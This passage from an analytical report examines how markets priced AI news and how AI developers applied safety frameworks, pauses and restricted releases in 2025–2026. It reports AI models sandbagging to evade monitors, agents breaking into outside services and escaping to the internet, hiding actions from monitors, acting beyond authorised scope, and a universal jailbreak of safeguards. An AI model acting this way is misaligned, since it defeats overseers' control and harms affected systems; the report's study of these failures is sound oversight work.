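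The share price is weaker evidence for that verdict than it looks. If the market rose 15% over the year and Nvidia's beta was 1.5, the market's rise would account for about 23 of the 58 percentage points, and the other 35 are within the range of ordinary movements. The verdict also depends on the date chosen. Fintool, a financial data company, says that Nvidia had recovered most of its losses by mid-February 2025, which suggests that investors had overreacted. But new American tariffs had pulled the whole market down by early April, and Nvidia's shares were then well below their price after the DeepSeek fall, so choosing that date would suggest an underreaction.

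The growth in chip demand also doesn't show that selling was a mistake at the time. Suppose investors had ignored the possibility that cheap training would halve Nvidia's value, then decided it had a 30% chance of happening. They should have valued the shares 15% lower, which is about how far the price fell. There would still have been a 70% chance that the fear would prove unfounded and the shares would recover, making a reasonable sale look like panic.

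A better argument for overreaction is that a probability of 30% was too high given what people knew. *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025), published on the day of the fall, argued that DeepSeek might be less of a danger to Nvidia than many assumed. Sellers therefore had access to the argument that people would use AI more if it were cheaper. But nobody knows what probability the sellers had in mind.

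### Software and cybersecurity shares in 2026

In early 2026, software shares fell after AI companies released new agent tools, which carry out multi-step office tasks. Investors worried that customers would use an AI agent instead of paying for specialised programs. This fall is harder to study than Nvidia's. When several tools come out close together, the news doesn't arrive on a single day, and the market may respond to all of them together. Funds that hold many software companies may also sell them all at once, including those that AI hardly threatens.

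The following months could not show whether investors were right, because most of a software company's value comes from distant profits. If profits grow 3% a year and investors discount them at 8%, about 79% of the company's value comes from profits more than five years away. Strong sales in the next few quarters would therefore not prove that investors had overreacted. Nor would falling share prices prove that they had underreacted, since later tools might have brought new bad news.

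Cybersecurity shares moved in spring 2026 after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it restricted because of its hacking ability. It isn't obvious whether they should have risen or fallen. Better AI hackers increase demand for protection, but an AI that finds security flaws might also replace some of the products cybersecurity companies sell. Suppose investors concluded that spending on protection would rise by 20%, and that AI developers would take a fifth of the total. Cybersecurity companies' expected revenue would fall by only 4%, so two large changes in investors' beliefs would produce a small change in share prices.

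A useful study of either episode would compare companies within the industry. If investors were responding to what the tools could do, shares should have fallen more at companies whose products an agent could copy than at companies that own data or hardware an agent can't reproduce. If they all fell by similar amounts, investors were more likely selling risky shares in general.

### Why transformative AI might raise interest rates

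Share prices mostly reflect which companies will make money from AI. Some economists look instead at long-term interest rates to find out whether investors expect AI to transform the whole economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that both very rapid growth and a high risk of human extinction should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now, and so do people who doubt they will be alive to spend their savings, so borrowers must pay more to persuade them to lend.

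A simplified version of the standard formula is

real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual risk of extinction + γ × expected growth

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With γ at 1, impatience at 1% and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that AI would raise growth to 10%, it would be 11%. If growth stayed at 2% but the annual risk of extinction were 5%, it would be 8%.

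Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating its likelihood. If investors were underestimating it, anyone who noticed could profit by betting on higher rates.

However, low rates are much weaker evidence against a moderate probability of explosive growth. If investors think there is a 10% chance that growth will jump to 10% immediately and stay there, and a 90% chance that it will remain at 2%, the 30-year rate in the example rises only from 3% to 3.3%. Even a 50% chance raises it only to about 5%. A bond's price is an average over the two futures, and a payment in 30 years is worth about 11 times as much today under ordinary growth as under explosive growth, so the ordinary future accounts for most of the price. Low long-term rates imply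 that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but many of them could still take it seriously.

The link between growth and interest rates may also be weaker than the formula suggests. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI leads to valuable goods that nobody can buy today, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people might save more to afford them.

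### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measures changes in US government bond yields, rather than their level, around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. The simple theory predicts that yields will rise if releases make investors expect faster growth or greater danger. Yields instead fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later.

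Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the result with 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. They also corrected for having tested many kinds of bond. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, a change as large as the one they found would arise by chance about 4% of the time. For 30 days on either side, it would do so 13% of the time, too often to rule out chance.

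They then divided the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier or later around each one. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier and did not change significantly around the other 13. Dropping any single release left the pattern much the same. Yields therefore seem to respond to news about AI progress, but in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues would predict.

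If investors follow the simple theory, each release lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the annual probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Extreme outcomes include extinction and an economy so rich that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, the total fall would be 1.5 points in expected growth, or almost 3 points in the annual probability of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these estimates are surprisingly large. It is hard to believe that three years of better AI models made investors expect so much less growth or consider extinction so much less likely.

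There are other reasons yields could fall even as investors become more optimistic about growth. In a model by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. AI can shift wealth towards people who own shares. People who rely on wages, who determine the price of safe bonds in the model, then have a worse future to save for. A related theory is that AI makes the rich richer, and they save a larger share of their gains than other people would. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, instead suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US government default, which counts against that idea.

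*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) raises a more basic objection. It adds many open models, whose weights anyone can download. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the 24 closed releases and rose by about as much around the 23 open ones, so the pooled effect was roughly zero. Open and closed models use similar technology, so the yield changes can't simply reflect beliefs about what AI will be able to do. Investors may care about who will profit from a model, or the release dates may coincide with unrelated news.

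The bond results may be a sign of underreaction. Rational revisions average out to zero, so yields should not keep falling each time a company releases a model. If the pattern is real, progress repeatedly surprised investors in the same direction, and someone who had noticed could have profited by buying bonds before each release. But 30 releases with overlapping windows are a small sample, and the pattern disappears when the open models are included. Andrews and Farboodi also found no consistent change in Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500 around the same releases, which is odd if investors were learning something important about AI.

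### Anthropic's share listing

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, two weeks after METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Investors could therefore consider METR's finding before buying shares, but without all the evidence. Anthropic had redacted some of it, partly because it was commercially sensitive, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Commercially sensitive information usually bears on a company's value, so investors had to value the shares without some of the most relevant facts.

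Investors had plenty of warnings about risk. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which had listed in June. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that AI progress might outpace its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models, and that a serious incident at any AI company could lead to sweeping regulation.

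These warnings are weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks the danger is. Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before they go public. A company that leaves out a risk may be sued later, so Anthropic would probably have included most of these warnings whether it thought the danger was 1% or 20%. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, argues that the filing even plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary. It also describes using AI to build better AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan. Investors were therefore reading about the same development as both a source of profit and a hazard.

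Prospective buyers' estimates of Anthropic's value fell before its listing. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that they thought the company was worth up to $2 trillion in early October and $1.4 to $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances. Their estimates fell to $1.2 to $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 dropped 6.4% on 5 November, the day METR published its report.

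Attributing that drop to METR would be a mistake. American midterm elections had taken place two days earlier, and investors were worried about a Democratic crackdown on AI and about the debt companies were taking on to build data centres. Anthropic had no market price yet, so nobody can calculate its abnormal return. It is also unclear whether the report should have raised or lowered Anthropic's value, since faster progress could bring higher profits, more accidents or stricter laws.

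Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. They opened at $111.50, 34% higher, and closed at $97.17. The company and its banks had chosen the $83 price before trading began, so the rise from it was not a reaction to news. The shares then lost 13% between the opening and the close, although nobody had learned much about Anthropic's models in that time. A price that moves so far in a day is an imprecise measure of what investors believe about AI.

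Some buyers had reasons that had little to do with AI's prospects. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds, which must buy the shares whatever their managers think of the company, would buy up to 30% of the offering by the end of the year. Only about 5% of Anthropic was offered, so a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers could set the price for the whole company.

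Anthropic's share price shows that investors expect large profits, not that they consider the company safe. Suppose faster progress doubles the company's value if all goes well, but also creates a 30% chance that an accident or a new law makes the shares worthless. The shares' expected value still rises by 40%. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so harm to anyone else affects the price only if Anthropic has to pay for it. The risk of extinction hardly affects the price, because no investor would be left to benefit from having sold.

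Later price changes will be just as hard to interpret. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study of 32 of the biggest share listings ever, in which shares in more than half of the companies fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year. A similar fall would therefore be fairly normal for Anthropic and would not by itself show that investors had overestimated AI in November.

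## Company decisions when a model may have crossed a capability threshold

When a new AI model may have crossed a capability threshold, its developer has to decide what to do with it. Most leading developers have set out in advance how they will decide, in a policy called a frontier safety framework. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

### How a test result becomes a duty

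An AI company's safety framework starts with a capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers can't test this directly, because they would have to ask novices to build a weapon. Instead, they give the model easier and safer tasks, such as questions about laboratory methods, and treat a good score as an early warning that the model may be approaching the threshold.

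When there are signs that a model may have crossed a capability threshold, the developer must either use harder tests to show that the model is still well below it or apply the safeguards its safety framework requires. Deployment safeguards are meant to stop users from getting dangerous help, and security safeguards are meant to stop thieves from copying the model's weights. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends how to rate a model and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models that reach the "High" threshold, and also during development for models that reach "Critical".

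Early-warning tests are better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming it. Suppose a model is 10% likely to have crossed the threshold. Every model above the threshold would pass an easy biology test, but so would 60% of those below it. A model that fails must be below the threshold, but a pass raises the 10% probability only to about 16%. As models improve, nearly all of them pass. If 95% of models below the threshold pass, a pass raises the probability to only 10.5%, and the test rules out very few models.

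Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for any model that the company had not shown to be sufficiently far below a capability threshold. Precautionary activation means applying safeguards because the developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer may do this even if it thinks the model is probably harmless.

### The case for making commitments early

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for these policies, which he calls if-then commitments, in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place and will delay the model if those safeguards are not ready. In his main example, the model can advise people well enough that someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months would have more than a 10% chance of producing and releasing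 a catastrophic weapon.

Karnofsky argues that people can agree on such a rule even if they disagree about when the danger will arrive. Those who expect it soon get safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little more than testing. The rule also gives testers a specific question to answer, and security teams know from it what they must have ready. A developer that waits for the science to mature may have a dangerous model and no time to build the safeguards.

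He admits that many of the tests and safeguards could look misguided within a year or two. In a second paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), he compares the early frameworks to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that a company improves through use. He warns that voluntary commitments won't stop companies from racing towards large profits, and that testers will probably never be able to completely rule out a dangerous capability.

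Karnofsky isn't neutral. He helped develop the idea in 2023, and 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* notes that he later joined Anthropic. His argument is strongest for safeguards that are cheap and easy to remove, because a developer that activates them by mistake can reverse the decision. It is weaker for a long pause, because the developer may never recover what it loses.

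### Acting without proof

Anthropic made the first major decision of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. But The Stack reports that both new Claude models also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers from succeeding, and that Opus 4 was no better than its predecessor on some computational biology tasks.

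Anthropic also ran an uplift trial, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported an average score of 63% for the group using Opus 4 and 25% for the group with only the internet. The difference is large, but the groups were small, and a good plan is much easier to produce than a weapon.

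Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not certain Claude Opus 4 posed a severe risk but could not rule it out. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous ones. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. The main drawback for users was that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate biology questions. Anthropic expected this to affect only a narrow range of traffic, and offered exemptions to vetted organisations. It said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

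Two months later, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test results were mixed. The model correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, while its predecessor o3 averaged 1.5, but it was no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. Seven biosecurity experts found that it could condense days of research into minutes, but that its mistakes could set back a moderately experienced user by months.

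OpenAI based its decision partly on the cumulative effect of small improvements, since its previous models had already been close to the threshold. Considering improvements cumulatively is a good defence against the underreaction to repeated evidence found in laboratory experiments. It also makes the High rating hard to reverse, because each new model is usually at least as capable as the last. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating a few weeks later.

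The safeguards for ChatGPT agent included automated monitoring of all its conversations and a ban on detailed help with biology that could be used for good or harm. The ban denied legitimate researchers some of the model's most useful help unless they qualified for a planned trusted-access programme. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, about 35% of what the main monitor flagged was acceptable, and it missed about 16% of the dangerous material. Error rates in ordinary use could be quite different.

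Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, confirmed to Fortune (2025) that the company had activated the safeguards without definitive evidence. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised this as an example for other developers to follow. But *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of OpenAI's safety claims, criticized the company's security standard for High models as so vague that an outsider could hardly prove the company had failed to meet it.

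In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again said that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*, success rates on OpenAI's hacking challenges had already risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI had rated the November model below High but predicted that others would cross the threshold soon.

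OpenAI added monitoring, limited the riskiest uses to trusted users and offered cybersecurity defenders $10 million in credits. Fortune's *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* reports that it also held back full API access, so businesses could not immediately automate the model's use at scale. OpenAI warned that its classifiers might affect security professionals' legitimate work while it adjusted them.

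Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless announced GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). Someone who read only his post would have thought that OpenAI had confirmed the capability. When a company activates safeguards as a precaution, outsiders can easily overreact in this way, because they learn what the company did but not how unsure it was.

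### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

The GPT-6 Astra case began in the same way but ended with much stronger evidence. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

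OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking ability. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of research tasks were still on hold. Monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as running the models.

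More testing then removed most of the doubt. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. This was weak evidence because the model might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with human experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

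OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) therefore rated the model Critical on 1 September. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, but the published expert assessments cover only one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI had to extrapolate. Even so, these results are stronger evidence of danger than a good score on an easy biology test, because a harmless model would be very unlikely to produce them.

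OpenAI released Astra two days later but at first limited its advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Ordinary users faced interruptions, even in work unrelated to security. If a monitor stopped a long task in ChatGPT, the user might have to review it before continuing, while in software built on the model, the task ended. OpenAI admitted it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

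OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught. This made monitoring, one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on, less dependable.

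### Whether AI helped novices in the laboratory

The biology decisions relied mostly on written tests and expert opinion. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI asked whether such evaluations measure the risk of amateurs developing biological weapons. A better test would have people do the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in February 2026.

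Researchers recruited 153 novices between June and August 2025 and gave them harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from genetic material. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either.

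This null result doesn't show that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong to activate safeguards. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without, which is too few to rule out even a doubling of the success rate. Combining the individual tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI could therefore hinder novices slightly or help them a lot.

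The trial also measured ordinary novices, while the experts who tested ChatGPT agent were most worried about a persistent, resourceful novice. These experts thought graduate students with laboratory experience would benefit more. The results came out nine months after Anthropic's decision and seven months after OpenAI's, so neither company could have used them in making those decisions.

Even if the results had been available, safeguards might still have been justified. Suppose a developer thought there was a 10% chance that its model gave dangerous help, and that the trial's null result was half as likely if the model gave such help as if it didn't. The result would lower the probability to 5.3%, still just above the 5% action threshold in the earlier example, so the developer should still have restricted the model. The trial was a good reason to reconsider the safeguards on models from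 mid-2025, but by the time it appeared, developers had replaced those models with stronger ones.

### Two similar models, two kinds of release

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made different decisions about who could use models with similar hacking abilities. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, including large technology companies and groups that maintain widely used software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT customers, with safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity.

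AISI tested both models on expert-level hacking tasks and on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on expert-level tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| Complete attacks on the simulated network | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| First users | Selected organisations | Paying ChatGPT customers |

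The margins of error on the expert tasks were about 8 or 9 percentage points, so AISI's tests gave no reason to think either model was more dangerous than the other. Because the simulated network had no defenders, the results also didn't show whether either model could break into a well-protected company.

Anthropic also reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In one test based on the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working attacks, while Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. The test left out some of a real browser's protections. Outsiders could not check most of the other findings, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers.

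Critics doubted that Mythos was as exceptional as Anthropic suggested. Altman called the announcement fear-based marketing, and Gary Marcus called it overblown. When the security company AISLE gave small, cheap models the sections of code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, the models detected several of them. This showed that part of the skill was already widely available, but not that a small model could have found the flaws without being given the relevant sections.

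Others argued that Mythos was simply on trend, which is plausible for AI's general abilities but not for hacking. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. In May, it found that both Mythos and GPT-5.5 were well above that trend. Even a model that improves at the expected rate can cross a capability threshold, so whether Mythos was on trend matters much less for deciding whether to release it than for forecasting the next model.

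It is reasonable to suspect that Anthropic's announcement was advertising, since the company benefited from the attention whether or not the danger was real. The announcement was therefore weak evidence. AISI's results were stronger evidence because AISI had no product to sell. They supported Anthropic's claim that Mythos was unusually capable, but they also undermined any suggestion that only Anthropic had such a model.

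Test results alone did not determine either release decision. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold Mythos, so it made its most restrictive decision outside that policy. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High, not Critical, which allowed release if the safeguards were good enough. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that got past those safeguards on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration error prevented AISI from confirming that the final version worked.

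Both decisions could be defensible if OpenAI's safeguards prevented most of the harm, or if defenders had already used Mythos to repair the most dangerous flaws. The jailbreak makes the first explanation doubtful, and 16 days was a short time for repairs. Anthropic's restriction was also easy to reverse, so it needed less evidence than a permanent one. It disadvantaged users and defenders who were not on the list, including small companies with few security staff.

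The companies' approaches soon became more alike. On 7 May, OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions for vetted defenders. *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the identity checks and stricter account security that came with it. In June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos more widely, and a product manager there told Axios the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch.

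### What Anthropic's new policy gave up

Anthropic weakened its written commitments six weeks before it announced Mythos. Its earlier policy required it to pause the training or release of a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that general promise. Under the new version, Anthropic would consider a delay mainly if it had a significant lead over its competitors and the risk of catastrophe was serious.

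One of Anthropic's stated reasons was that the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory study could provide better evidence, but developers would have more powerful models by the time it finished, as happened with the trial by Hong and colleagues.

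Anthropic also cited competition, arguing in the new policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, this could lead to "a world that is less safe" (quoted by Axios). It added that governments had been slow to act and that no company could achieve the highest levels of security alone. It replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

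Critics replied that a promise to pause is most useful when evidence is ambiguous and competitors are close, because that is when a company will be most tempted to continue. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, worried that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that alarmed people. Anthropic had also abandoned an earlier promise. In 2023, it had committed to defining safety Level 4 before it reached Level 3. It released Opus 4 under Level 3 without having publicly defined Level 4, and said that a later version of the policy had replaced the promise.

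The argument from competition has some force, because a pause by one company prevents only a small part of the loss if rivals would cause most of the harm anyway. In the earlier example, the action threshold rose from 5% to 50% when a restriction prevented only a tenth of the loss. Karnofsky's original proposal also allowed a company to abandon its commitments if someone who ignored them was close to building a more capable model.

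However, every leading developer can make the same argument about the others, and then nobody pauses. The argument also assumes that a company's restraint has no effect on its rivals. The argument from ambiguity is even weaker, because not knowing whether a model is dangerous doesn't reduce the expected harm. That uncertainty is a reason to look for better evidence and to prefer measures that are easy to reverse. Anthropic needed a less disruptive response than a full pause, and its restricted release of Mythos showed that one was available.

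### What the frameworks commit companies to

Even before this change, the frameworks contained few firm commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 frameworks for each criterion would have scored 54%.

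The standard was demanding for such a young industry, and the researchers graded what companies had written rather than what they did. A company could score badly and still act cautiously, as Anthropic did with Mythos when its policy didn't require it to. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without a defined limit, outsiders judging these decisions can't tell how probable a danger must be before the company should act.

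Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important measures like a pause, which left them room to decide later. Several judged their own risk relative to their competitors', which could allow standards to fall across the industry. Some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had learned something or had simply lowered its standards.

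In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, which dated largely from 2023. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described a process in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. Developers must also provide safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use.

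This process puts more of the burden of proof on the developer, because a lack of good evidence can now stop a model from advancing. Under the old approach, a worrying test result led to extra safeguards. OpenAI says the new requirements have slowed its releases. Its own staff still judge whether the evidence is good enough, though a committee of the foundation that controls the company may oversee their decisions.

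## Company pauses and withheld releases after incidents

Unlike a test score, an incident proves that a model can do something in the real world, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would do it. If a model breaks into a real company's systems in one of 1,000 test runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. Outsiders often don't know how many runs there were, so they can't calculate even that range. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during hacking tests, of which two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the others involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. Without the number of runs for each model, these counts don't show that Mythos 5 was more likely to misbehave.

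The incidents of 2026 mostly happened in unusual conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that hacking tests reward persistence and that evaluators run them many thousands of times, often after removing the model's safeguards. Ordinary use should therefore produce fewer incidents per run. But Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, so it could easily have missed some incidents.

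An incident is evidence about the company as well as the model, because the company's controls failed to prevent it. An incident can therefore justify a pause even if the model is no more capable than its developer thought.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's technical report says that unsanctioned activity by its agents had caused an outage by 4 July. The security team made repairs, and hacking evaluations resumed. The Hugging Face break-in followed on 11–13 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had also broken into four other services.

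OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then allowed this again in stages. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI kept the largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

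The safeguards included stronger isolation and much wider monitoring. OpenAI had not previously monitored all training and test runs that used tools. Under the new rules, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it was false.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. Its announcement did not give the results of the smaller runs, so outsiders could not tell whether those results justified the restart. It did report a test based on the Hugging Face incident. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. A test like this can show how often a model behaves this way, which an incident can't, but a model that recognises the test might behave better than it would in use.

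The August safeguards failed within a month. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models. Little harm seems to have resulted, but the incident was strong evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. If OpenAI had previously put the chance of that at 10%, and thought such a failure was 15 times as likely with inadequate safeguards as with adequate ones, the incident should have raised its estimate to more than 60%. That would justify a wider pause than the first one.

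The second pause lasted 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, though OpenAI didn't disclose this until 23 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions.

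These attacks were better grounds for a restart than a list of new rules would have been, because they tested whether the controls worked. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but more difficult routes might remain. OpenAI could estimate how many flaws it missed by comparing the results of independent teams. If two teams each found ten flaws and eight were the same, there would probably be about 12 or 13 in all. If only two were the same, there might be about 50.

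Outside reviewers could check only part of this work. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

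On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of its authorised work. Unlike the two training pauses, this decision came from test results and kept the model from the public. By December, AISI was testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

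### Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during tests, after an outside evaluator's environment gave them internet access by mistake. Anthropic stopped outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks, it also paused its higher-risk training environments, which are simulated settings where models practise tasks.

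Before restarting its evaluations, Anthropic added a monitor that blocks suspected escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a human. It asked outside evaluators to adopt similar precautions. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed human review or a better monitor. Anthropic had also searched records of recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its isolated environment to reach outside systems.

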